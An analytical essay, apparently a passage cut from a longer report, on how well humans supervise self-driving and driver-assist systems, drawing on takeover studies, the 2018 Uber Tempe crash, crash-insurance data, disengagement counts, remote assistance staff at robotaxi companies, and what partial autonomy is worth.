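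An average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and they are the most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, pointed out that individual drivers could take much longer than the average, and that the analysis covered how quickly people took over but not how well. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

People take over faster when the car alerts them. Zhang and colleagues found that alerts saved 0.58 seconds when they compared conditions within the same study. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates alerts with a much larger reduction of 64.7%. The system can give an alert only if it has detected a problem. If the camera never picks up the trunk, the driver has to realise without an alert that the car isn't going to brake.

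### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Drivers may fail to realise that they need to take over even while looking straight at the obstacle. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, all of whom worked at Volvo, tested this on a track with 76 drivers (*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 2018). Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues later examined how the same drivers had reacted (*Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, 2021).

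Each participant supervised a Volvo that followed another car at up to 70 km/h (43 mph), while a safety driver in the back seat stood in for the automation. The researchers had told participants that the system had limits and that they must step in when necessary, giving objects in the lane as an example. Participants who looked away too often or for too long got reminders.

After the test car had driven faultlessly for 30 minutes, the car ahead suddenly changed lanes, revealing a garbage bag or an inflatable car about 60 metres, or three seconds, away. The participant could have seen it briefly from a crest about eight seconds earlier. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning.

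Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%, with a 95% interval of roughly 18% to 39%) hit the object while looking at it. The crash rate was similar for the bag and the car, and whether or not drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel. Everyone who crashed reported high trust that the system would handle the object, and 95% of them said afterwards that they had expected it to act. The drivers who reported low trust all avoided the object.

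With a 28% miss rate, a system that fails once in 10,000 situations and its driver would together fail once in about 36,000, far short of the one in a million that a 99% catch rate would give. Three seconds is short notice, so drivers would probably do better with most real failures. But these drivers had seen the system work for only half an hour, and an owner who has seen it work for months may do worse.

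Part of the difficulty is that a car about to brake late looks just like a car that isn't going to brake at all. A driver who waits to find out uses up the time needed to stop. This explanation fits the simulator results in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, where drivers supervising a hands-off system made their first move significantly later and closer to a collision than drivers in manual control. Only one difference in how soon they first looked at a hazard was significant, and it may have been due to chance, so the delay seems to come mostly after the driver has seen the hazard.

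### Whether frequent overrides keep drivers alert

Most overrides are routine, unlike the one in Volvo's experiment. A driver may take over before an awkward roundabout, or press the accelerator after the car slows for a shadow. In these cases, the driver usually has time and often expects to intervene. In an emergency override, the driver has to notice an unexpected failure and correct it within two or three seconds.

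A system that needs frequent help could be safer to supervise than a better one if routine overrides keep drivers ready for emergencies, and some evidence suggests they do. Zhang and colleagues found that people took over about a second faster the second time than the first. At 40 mph, a car travels 59 feet in that time. People who could anticipate the takeover were about half a second faster, though few studies tested this. Older research on other kinds of automation also found that people detect failures less reliably when failures are rare.

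But the practice may not carry over to a different kind of failure. In experiments, the second takeover often comes soon after the first and may repeat the same scenario. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* warns that participants who repeatedly see only a few kinds of failure may become highly practised at those. A driver who has overridden dozens of needless stops has practised pressing the accelerator, but would need to brake for a fallen tree.

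Frequent failures can also make people stop using the system. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one Tesla driver described the car braking from 80 mph to about 40 on an interstate in perfect weather, and didn't use the feature for about a month afterward. The driver was probably more alert during that month, but was driving manually instead of supervising the system.

Drivers therefore probably get better at handling failures they see often, but there is little reason to expect the same improvement with rare ones. If a car meets 2.5 braking situations a mile and its system fails in one of every 50,000, the driver has to correct a failure about once every 20,000 miles, which is more than a year of driving for most people. Almost all of those failures will involve ordinary situations, and hardly any driver will get practice with a failure involving a tree.

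### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph with a trained operator behind the wheel. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The table gives the sequence of events.

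| Seconds before impact | System | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects an object, then classes it at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an imminent collision but holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to plan a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
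| 0.02 | Still on course to hit the woman | Starts to steer |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph. Its software didn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it discarded her previous positions every time it reclassified her, so it never predicted her path correctly. Such crossings weren't very rare, since Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers.

Uber had built in the one-second delay to avoid unneeded braking and to give the operator a chance to act. After that second, the software would brake hard only if it could prevent the crash entirely. Uber had thus reduced false stops partly by relying on the operator to prevent the collisions that its software wouldn't. The company had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, because the two systems' radars could interfere. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements,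 its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.

The operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding, and probably could have avoided the woman or hit her at a lower speed. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate oversight as a contributing factor. It described her long glances away from the road as a typical effect of complacency about automation, and wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring a system for failures.

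Uber's records suggest that other operators had the same problem. The company rarely checked video from inside the cars, but in less than a year it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two people to one. The operator in the crash had driven the route in autonomous mode 73 times. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control within three seconds. She missed the later failure, which came without a useful alert.

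We can't estimate what share of failures test drivers miss from a single death. The essay *Safety Drivers for Robocars* discusses how much risk the public should tolerate, given that neither the cars nor their safety drivers will be perfect. It compares them to teenage learners, who also drive on public roads with an adult beside them. The comparison is sensible because what matters is the combined failure rate of the car and its safety driver. But an adult beside a learner sees many mistakes and expects more, while the Uber operator was watching a car that handled nearly every situation.

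### Crash records of supervised cars

These systems keep the car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, mainly on highways. If drivers supervised them well, cars with the systems should crash less often than similar cars without them. The insurers' institute IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), looked for this effect in Nissans and BMWs (IIHS, 2024).

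In HLDI's analysis of insurance claims, Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and Nissan's supervised system, ProPILOT Assist, brought no measurable further reduction. BMWs with the same two safety features had 13% fewer such claims, or 25% fewer if they also had adaptive cruise control. BMW's supervised system brought no further significant reduction.

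Jessica Cicchino of IIHS then used police reports from 17 states to study the kinds of crash that such systems might prevent. Rogues with warnings, emergency braking and adaptive cruise control had 54% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead than Rogues with no crash avoidance features, and those with ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer. These figures imply that Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had about 17% fewer such crashes than those with the first set of features, which looks like a worthwhile gain.

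But the benefit was just as large on slower roads, where drivers have little reason to use the system, and the differences were largest in the dark. Cicchino found that Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have the better headlights, which probably explains part of the gap. The supervised BMWs showed no significant reduction in lane-departure crashes. David Harkey, who heads IIHS, compared partial automation to "power windows or heated seats".

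This is decent evidence against a large safety benefit from those systems, but it doesn't rule out a small one. Neither study could establish whether the system was on when the car crashed. If drivers used it for a tenth of their miles and it prevented 30% of crashes on those miles, total crashes would fall by about 3%, which would be easy to miss. A small increase in crashes could be missed for the same reason. Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* covers the institute's explanation of how some driver aids may increase distraction.

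The cars were from model years 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may do better. The findings also may not apply to systems that handle city streets, such as Tesla's, whose drivers have to supervise stops at lights and crosswalks as well as lane keeping.

### What override counts measure

Because crashes are rare, people often judge these systems by how often a person takes over. California's DMV has long collected annual reports of disengagements, occasions when a test car's automated mode switched off or its safety driver took control. Tesla owners log their drives with the company's system on a volunteer website, the FSD Community Tracker, which calculates the miles between disengagements that the owners consider critical.

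Drivers sometimes override a system that would have coped, and they can miss real failures, so a trend in overrides can be misleading. Suppose a fleet meets a million braking situations and its system would fail in 100. Cautious drivers catch 99 of these failures and also take over 1,900 times when the system would have coped. The log contains 1,999 overrides, or about one per 500 situations, although the system's failure rate is one in 10,000.

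A year later the software is no better, but the drivers trust it more. They take over needlessly only 900 times and catch 90 of the 100 failures, so the log now contains 990 overrides. Judged by overrides, the system is twice as good, but the number of failures the drivers miss has risen from one to ten.

Some disengagements also have little to do with driving. Drivers in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described Tesla's software failing to detect their hand on the wheel, warning them anyway and sometimes switching itself off. The driver who stopped using the system for a month or so after a needless stop would have logged no miles with it in that time, so the worst experiences can reduce the data collected afterward.

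California's figures come from trained drivers and include official mileage, but companies choose their own test roads and have some discretion over which takeovers to report. A company that moves its testing from quiet suburbs to a city centre may report more disengagements even if its system has improved. Tesla's volunteers drive on a wide range of roads, but they are self-selected, and each decides which takeovers count as critical. Both sources count miles instead of braking situations, so neither distinguishes braking for a red light from braking for a fallen tree.

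To get a failure rate, a company would have to reconstruct each override, work out what the system would have done without it, and also search for failures that nobody corrected. Tesla and the robotaxi companies have the data to attempt this. Outsiders can best use override counts to track one system with the same drivers on the same roads, but even then the counts can fall because drivers trust the system more, even if the software hasn't improved.

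### Driver monitoring

The main argument for monitoring drivers is that it lowers the joint failure rate. If a driver catches 90% of the system's failures and monitoring raises that to 95%, the driver and the system together fail half as often, with no change to the driving software. A sensor in the steering wheel can check for hands, and a camera can check where the driver is looking. The system can then warn an inattentive driver, and stop assisting if the driver ignores the warnings.

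In Volvo's experiment, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 drivers still crashed. All 21 were looking at the object they hit, so even a perfect gaze monitor would not have warned them at that moment. There was an earlier warning sign, however, as about 70% of them had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half-hour. Because all 76 drivers were eligible for reminders, the experiment can't show how many more would have crashed without them.

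Cameras also can't detect whether someone is thinking about the road. According to *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, drivers' minds tend to wander unintentionally when the task is monotonous, as supervising often is.

Driver monitors in production cars can also miss more obvious lapses. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es using Ford's BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. CNN (2026) reported that neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away, and that the monitoring system had missed glances away from the road. In one of the crashes, which killed two people, the driver was intoxicated and using a phone. NTSB found that overreliance on the automation had contributed to both crashes, and called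 for better monitoring and stronger federal standards.

There is little evidence yet on whether driver monitoring reduces crashes. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes an HLDI study of insurance claims for Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023. Claims for damage to other people's property fell by 13% with emergency braking alone and by 39% with the fullest set of features. Adding most features reduced claims further, but adding Driver Attention Alert, which looks for signs of fatigue or distraction, did not.

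That is a weak test of monitoring in supervised cars. The alert works only after about 20 minutes of driving between 41 and 86 mph, so it may rarely have come on, and none of the feature sets included continuous steering. A better test would compare supervised cars that differ only in how strictly they monitor the driver, and count how often drivers missed a failure.

Victor and colleagues concluded that designers should either stop relying on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is still driving and the system only assists. Lane-keeping software that needs steady help from the driver's hands could make this clear, because the driver would never think the car can manage alone. It would also remove much of the relief from driving that people buy these systems for.

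## Remote staff who help driverless cars

The remote staff who advise a driverless car usually learn of a problem only when its software sends them a request, whereas a supervising driver watches the road all the time.

### How a request works

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven US companies about their remote staff, and all seven, including the driverless truck company Aurora (2026), replied by letter. Motional's letter describes a car that encounters unusual traffic controls in a pick-up area. The software detects its own uncertainty, stops the car, and sends the remote centre a view of the scene with a proposed plan. An agent approves the plan or suggests another path, such as two lane changes to get around a blockage. The software then checks the surroundings again and moves the car only if the way is clear. If the agent can't solve the problem, the car remains stopped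 and Motional may send someone to it.

Waymo's cars also send requests when the software could carry on without an answer. An agent with the right certification from a shared pool answers the request and then returns to the pool. The average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", according to Waymo's letter, and the software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. A raw count of requests would therefore overstate how much the cars depend on people.

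The mix of requests changes as the software improves. In 2022 about 90% of Motional's remote interactions were about getting past unusual stationary obstacles, and now about 6% are. (Those are shares, so they don't show how far the total has fallen.)

Six of the seven companies say their staff never drive the car. Tesla's staff can drive it at up to 10 mph as a last resort, but they can take control only when it is stationary or barely moving. This avoids waiting for someone to fetch a stranded car, but at least one reported Tesla crash happened while a remote operator was in control. Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving, which lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. As of February, nobody had used it outside training.

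The table combines the letters with the companies' later answers to Senator Edward J. Markey's staff, which appear in his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

| Company | Where the remote staff work | Can they drive the car? | One-way delay in the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
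| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Yes, up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Zoox | Several US centres | No | 333 ms at worst |
| Motional | Las Vegas | No | 300 ms to the staff, 80 ms back |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor | No | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 ms |
| Aurora | Texas and Pittsburgh | No | Not given |

Markey's office criticises Waymo for using staff abroad, partly because the delay is longer. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no study or federal standard sets a limit on the delay for remote advice. The connection probably adds less delay than the person who has to look at the picture. At 40 mph a car travels about 15 feet in 250 milliseconds, and about 59 feet in each second that the person spends looking.

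### How many cars one person can help

Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time in February 2026 and a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one agent for every 43 cars, but many cars are parked or charging at any moment. The fleet was driving about 4 million miles a week, or 24,000 miles every hour. If the moving cars averaged 15 mph, there would be about 1,600 of them at once, or 23 per agent. These figures are already dated, because Waymo was operating in six US cities at the time and was in 15 by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

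All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars get help. Waymo's staffing puts a rough upper limit on how many requests people can answer. With 70 agents on duty at all times, they work 11,760 hours a week, so the fleet drives about 340 miles for each hour of an agent's time. If a request takes a minute, the agents could answer at most one every 5.7 miles. The real rate is probably well below that, because agents can't be busy every minute and the 70 include a team that deals with crashes and the police.

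The only detailed figures on how often remote staff help come from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, in 2023. Newsio's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023) reports that Cruise's cars were in a remote session 2–4% of the time. Cruise had one agent for every 15 to 20 cars, and agents answered more than 98% of sessions within three seconds. At 15 mph, one session every 4.5 miles means one every 18 minutes, and 3% of that is about 32 seconds, so a typical session was probably short. As at Waymo, the software often resolved the question before anyone looked.

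Suppose a car averages 15 mph and sends a request every 10 miles, or every 40 minutes. If each request takes a staff member one minute, one person can cover 40 cars, and a fleet of 1,000 keeps 25 people busy.

In practice 25 people would be too few, because requests arrive irregularly and staff with no slack can't work off a queue. With 30 people, standard queueing formulas imply that about a quarter of requests would have to wait, for 12 seconds on average. With 35, only about 4% would wait, for about 6 seconds. (The formulas assume that requests arrive at random and that handling times vary widely around one minute.)

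That works only while the cars need help at different times. If all 1,000 cars request help at once, 25 people take 40 minutes to help them all, and the average car waits about 20 minutes. The ten extra people who nearly eliminated waiting on an ordinary day would only cut the 40 minutes to 29.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and some Waymo cars stopped at dead traffic signals. The cars could cross a dark junction by themselves, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe, then waited for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in these requests created a backlog.

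Waymo (2026) later gave California's Public Utilities Commission a fuller account. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. They had no notable trouble with dark signals until about 5 p.m., when requests rose far above the usual level. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The car eventually drove on after over 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the others. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, puts the number of retrievals at 63 or more.

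The 7,000 crossings alone don't explain the backlog. Even if every crossing had produced a one-minute request, requests spread evenly from noon to 6 p.m. would have kept only about 19 people busy. Probably the requests came in bunches, they took longer than usual, or too few of the agents on duty had the right certification. Stalled cars can also create more requests by blocking other cars. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis blocked others, and that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. That is hard if agents handle each car's request separately. The outage also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), but Waymo doesn't name this as a cause in its account.

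The delays affected people outside the cars. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A stalled Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides, so the suspension didn't quickly clear the streets.

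Since the December power outage in San Francisco, Waymo has added an alert for sudden rises in requests to remote staff about traffic lights without power. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that its cars there need less confirmation from those staff. A Waymo manager told a city hearing in March that cars in a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at such lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

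This is probably a better remedy than hiring, since no affordable number of staff could answer a whole fleet at once. But it also removes a check. Waymo hasn't said how often an agent's answer kept a car from crossing when it shouldn't have, so outsiders can't tell how much safety the check provided. Waymo's count of 7,000 crossings doesn't show this, because it includes only successful ones. The new system also deals specifically with blackouts. Koopman wants companies to plan for hurricanes and earthquakes too, and to have enough remote staff for a surge. An earthquake could both darken the signals and block streets with rubble, and telling the cars about the power cut wouldn't get them around the rubble.

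### Koopman's four conditions

Koopman thinks that robotaxis can't yet do without remote staff, except within very narrow limits. In his view the arrangement is safe only if four things hold:

1. The car recognises when it needs help.
2. The helper understands the scene.
3. The helper has the time and the means to resolve it.
4. The helper seldom makes a mistake that the car can't catch.

A car that has to brake suddenly can't rely on its software to detect when it needs help. In the example of the tree that comes into view 200 feet ahead of a car travelling at 40 mph, if the software misses the trunk, or mistakes it for a shadow with the overconfidence that Koopman warns about, it registers no uncertainty and so doesn't request help.

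Even if the software flags a situation as uncertain, the car has to brake before asking a remote agent for help. Braking at 0.7 g, it has about 2.1 seconds to commit to stopping. An agent who answered after three seconds, which was a good response time at Cruise, would be too late.

Waymo accepts this and says it doesn't design its requests for remote help to avoid collisions in real time. When one of its cars hit a child in Santa Monica, the remote agent helped after the impact, as is usual. According to the NTSB, the car was travelling at 17 mph and braked but still hit the child, who reported minor injuries. The agent then called 911 and later gave the car directions for moving to the kerb.

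Remote staff can still reduce missed braking indirectly. If they can get a car moving again within seconds of a needless stop, the stop does less harm, and the company can set the software to brake at a lower probability of a real obstacle. The benefit is smaller on fast roads, where the main danger of braking needlessly is a crash from behind.

In slower situations, such as a closed lane or a stopped school bus, there may be time to ask a remote agent for help, but the live picture may not be enough for the agent to work out what is going on. Koopman's examples include a "road closed" sign that the car passed a quarter of a mile back, and a person on the ground who may have tripped or been struck. He thinks understanding a complex scene could take tens of seconds or longer. Longer requests require more staff. If the average request takes two minutes instead of one, each person can cover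 only 20 cars.

An agent who understands the problem may still be unable to solve it. San Francisco's fire department says that when Waymo's staff can't move a car remotely, firefighters may have to move it themselves. They did so at the substation fire that caused the power cut.

### Whether the car stays in charge

The companies mainly respond to these concerns by saying that the software stays in control and can refuse bad advice. Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe even if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. Zoox says its cars wouldn't follow outdated guidance that conflicted with their actual surroundings. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

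This is a good safeguard against advice that would lead to a collision, because the software can check for itself whether the path is clear. It is much weaker when the software has asked the agent to interpret something. Koopman gives the example of a car that asks whether a traffic light is red. If the agent gets the colour wrong, the car is unlikely to detect the mistake in time.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a similar incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. Its software sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The car had handled the braking situation correctly up to that point, but the agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still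 out. There was no crash. Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or had a slow connection, but the agent's location in Michigan makes both less likely.

If a driverless car always follows the answers it gets from remote staff, they make it safer only if they are wrong less often than the software would have been in the same situations. Suppose the software alone would handle one braking situation in 10,000 wrongly, and that it requests help in half of those cases. Suppose it also requests help in many situations it would have handled correctly, so that it sends one request per 100 situations. Without help, it would have been wrong in about one in 200 of the situations where it sends a request, so the staff must be wrong less often than that. Staff who were wrong once in 100 requests would raise the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1.5 in 10,000.

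A car that can reject some of the wrong answers would do better than this, and staff are probably more accurate on easy questions. When an agent makes a mistake, Waymo immediately decertifies them until they have retrained. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote programme and found that it followed industry best practice. But none of the seven letters to Markey includes an error rate for remote staff's answers.

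## Whether frequent override removes the value of autonomy

The value of a nearly driverless car depends largely on whether it needs a remote agent or a supervising driver. A remote agent answers one car's request and moves on to the next, while a supervising driver has to watch one car for the whole trip.

### A car that needs rescuing once in a hundred trips

*Value of the Long Tail* (Wentworth, 2020) describes a hypothetical self-driving car whose driver has to step in to prevent an accident on one trip in 100. Wentworth guesses that it would deliver less than 10% of the economic value of a fully self-driving car, and maybe less than 1%. He reasons that the car still needs a driver and that most of the value comes from removing the driver, but he doesn't derive the percentages from data. He measures that value as an extra hour every weekday for every American worker, roughly the average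 round-trip commute.

If a trip is ten miles long and has 2.5 braking situations a mile, 100 trips contain 2,500 of them. If the car fails once per 100 trips and all the failures are braking failures, it mishandles one braking situation in 2,500. A commuter would have to take over about once every ten weeks, but would have to watch on every trip because nobody knows in advance which trip it will be.

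Wentworth had encountered the same problem at a mortgage company that wanted to approve loans instantly. About 90% of the approval conditions were fairly easy to automate, but most loans had an unusual feature, such as alimony income or an ex-spouse on the title. If a loan has 20 conditions and the software handles each one 90% of the time, it finishes only about 12% of loans without a person (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

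Partial automation can still be worthwhile if one person oversees many tasks at once. Wentworth gives two reasons why that may not work. A person who has to be called may arrive too late, and they may need context beyond the task they are called for. The requirements for a mortgage, for example, depend on one another, so an employee who handles one of them has to understand the whole application.

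Both problems affect a driver who looks up from a book when a tree comes into view 200 feet ahead. At 40 mph, the driver has about 2.1 seconds to start an emergency stop and must spend some of that working out what is happening.

### Whether value jumps at a threshold

One reply in the online discussion of Wentworth's argument is that value stays low until reliability passes a threshold, and then rises quickly. A product that fails 0.1% of the time might win 1% of its potential market, one that fails 0.01% of the time might win half, and one that fails 0.001% of the time might win nearly all of it. These figures are made up too. A software engineer described a service at work that can't fully handle missing data, so it gets restarted whenever its key data changes. Making it 90% resilient would achieve nothing, because it would still need the restarts.

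Crash rates give some idea of where the threshold lies for cars. Kalra and Paddock's figure for human drivers is 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or about one per 53,000 ten-mile trips. Without a supervisor, a car that fails once in 100 trips would crash about 500 times as often as human drivers do. At one failure in 10,000 trips, it would still crash about five times as often, so winning half the market at a 0.01% failure rate looks optimistic. At one in 100,000, it would crash about half as often.

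Both sides therefore agree that Wentworth's car is worth little compared with a driverless one, but they disagree about how to get from one to the other. If the threshold is within reach, a company can reach it by testing the car and fixing its faults, without handling every rare situation. Wentworth doubts that fixing faults one at a time is enough. Waymo's growth from six US cities in February 2026 to 15 by August looks more like the result of crossing a threshold than of gradual improvement, although money and permits also affect how fast a company can expand.

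### What automatic emergency braking is worth

Another reply is that partial automation has value of its own. Wentworth agrees that features such as emergency braking and cruise control are valuable, but thinks they are far less valuable than the hour freed by not having to drive.

Emergency braking has the best evidence. Carmakers and NHTSA share data through PARTS, a partnership run by the non-profit MITRE. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combines equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states. The study uses quasi-induced exposure, which doesn't require mileage data. This method compares the crashes that a feature should prevent with control crashes that it shouldn't affect. If cars without the feature hit the vehicle ahead 200 times for every 100 control crashes, and cars with it do so 102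 times, the feature has cut those crashes by 49%.

| Feature | Crashes it should prevent | Reduction in all such crashes | Reduction in those with moderate or worse injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Hitting the vehicle ahead | 49.1% | 55.3% |
| Pedestrian emergency braking | Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar | 8.5% | 7.9% |
| Lane departure warning and lane keeping | Running off the road | 5.3% | 9.2% |
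| The same, plus lane centring | Running off the road | 4.4% | 10.6% |

(For pedestrians and cyclists, the third column covers only crashes with a possible or definite injury.)

Braking for vehicles has also improved. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness*, a summary of the partnership's broader crash study, reports a 46% reduction for model years 2015–2017 and 52% for 2021–2023. Both studies count cars built with the feature, even if it was switched off when they crashed, so a working system probably does somewhat better.

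Of the features in the table, lane centring is the closest to supervised self-driving because it steers continuously. Adding it to lane keeping made no clear difference. This fits the insurers' finding that supervised systems on Nissans and BMWs brought little measurable safety benefit beyond the simpler features.

Emergency braking is worth having even though it fails to prevent about half of the crashes it is designed for, because the person is still driving and the system backs them up. It also acts so rarely that drivers probably don't come to depend on it. In a supervised car, the person has to back up the machine, which people do poorly.

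Automating even one step, such as braking, can prevent many crashes. *Cross-vehicle injury spillovers of ADAS functions* (2026) cites a 2017 study by Jessica Cicchino, who found 27% fewer front-to-rear crashes among cars that only warn the driver and 50% fewer among cars that also brake automatically.

The bar for such a system can also be low. IIHS explains that to count towards the carmakers' voluntary commitment, a system only had to slow the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. Many current systems do much better. Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026) reports that four 2026 models tested at intersections by the motoring organisation AAA avoided collisions in the standardised scenarios, but three of them crashed when another vehicle turned into their path. That failure is tolerable in a system that backs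 up a driver, but it would make a driverless car unfit for release.

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Many of those drivers already had emergency braking, so comparing the 91% with the 49% reduction from emergency braking probably understates how much better Waymo does.

### Testing the 10% guess

A rough calculation shows how much Wentworth's guess depends on what counts as value. PARTS cites a NHTSA estimate that crashes cause nearly $1.4 trillion of harm a year in the United States. Suppose 15% of that harm comes from cars hitting the vehicle ahead, and emergency braking on every car prevents 49% of that share. The benefit would then be about $103 billion a year.

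If driverless cars freed 120 million commuters for an hour on 250 days a year, and each hour were worth $15, the freed time would be worth $450 billion a year. Emergency braking alone is worth about 23% as much. If driverless cars also prevented 80% of the harm from crashes, their total value would be about $1.57 trillion a year, and emergency braking alone would deliver 6.6% of it.

Wentworth's upper guess of 10% therefore looks reasonable if the full value includes safety, and too low if it includes only time. His lower guess of 1% looks too low either way. However, nearly all new cars already have emergency braking, so that benefit doesn't count toward the value of a supervised self-driving system, which may add almost no further safety.

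The $15 is also uncertain. An hour as a passenger is worth less than a free hour at home, because the commuter is still in a car and may feel sick when reading. If people value it half as much, the $450 billion falls to $225 billion. Freed time would be worth more to someone who can sleep or work in the car, but a person supervising the system can do neither.

Owners evidently get something from supervised driving besides safety. In early 2026, Tesla charged American owners $99 a month for its supervised software. In May, its fleet drove about 29 million miles a day with the software, or roughly 10 miles a day for each of the 2.9 million cars in NHTSA's red-light investigation. The fleet has grown since NHTSA made that estimate, so the true average is probably lower. Many drivers seem to find watching less tiring than driving, even though they must stay attentive.

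Tesla charges $299 a month for its driverless Cybercab, about three times the fee for its supervised software. If the supervised software provided only 1–10% of the value of a driverless car, and prices followed value, it would cost between $3 and $30 a month. Prices are weak evidence, though, because the Cybercab's fee also covers maintenance and tyres, and a supervised Tesla can be used in far more places.

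Buyers' willingness to pay also leaves out benefits to other people. Emergency braking protects the people in the car ahead, who pay nothing for it, while the time freed from driving mostly benefits the person who bought the car. That gives governments a reason to require good braking but not to subsidise time-saving features.

### Why warning time matters more than frequency

Three kinds of override affect the value of a car very differently.

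| Kind of override | Example | Can the person look away? | Can someone who can't drive travel alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At short notice | The car starts to enter a junction on red | No | No |
| With ample warning | The car will reach heavy snow in ten minutes | Yes, until the warning | Only if the car can stop safely and get help |
| By choice | The driver wants to take a mountain road by hand | Yes | Yes |

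Suppose one car needs its driver every 20 minutes but always gives 30 seconds' warning, and the driver then takes over for two minutes. The driver is free for 17.5 minutes out of every 20, or 87.5% of the time. A second car needs its driver only once in 20 hours, but without warning, so its driver has no free time even though the car needs help 60 times less often.

Drivers know where to expect red lights, so if a car failed only at red lights, its driver could look up at each one and read in between. With one light per mile and an average speed of 25 mph, the car would reach a light every 2.4 minutes. The driver would be free for most of the trip, but only for about two minutes at a time, which is too short for sleep or most kinds of work. The driver would also have to trust the car completely everywhere else.

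Fallen trees are rare, but a car can't give the driver much warning of one around a bend. If the car stops by itself and then asks the driver to find a way past, the driver has plenty of time to take over instead of having to do so at short notice. A car that always stops safely but often gets stuck is therefore much more useful to someone who wants to look away from the road than a car that rarely gets stuck but sometimes misses a braking situation.

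An override by choice does not take away the driver's freedom to do other things. A driver who takes control to pass a slow lorry could have kept reading instead. Disengagement counts that include such overrides make a car look less useful than it is.

Having to take over is a bigger problem for people who can't drive, such as blind people, children and many older people, because they can't take the wheel however much warning they get. If a car needed a driver on one trip in 100, a person who couldn't drive and made two trips a day would be stranded about every seven weeks. A supervised car has no value to such a person travelling alone, however good its software is. A driverless car with remote help can have nearly its full value if staff can usually get it moving again or send somebody to it.

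### Cars that let the driver look away

Level 3 systems let the driver look away from the road and are meant to give warning before an override is needed. Mercedes-Benz began selling one in Germany in 2022, at first for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h (37 mph), but left it out of the updated S-Class in early 2026.

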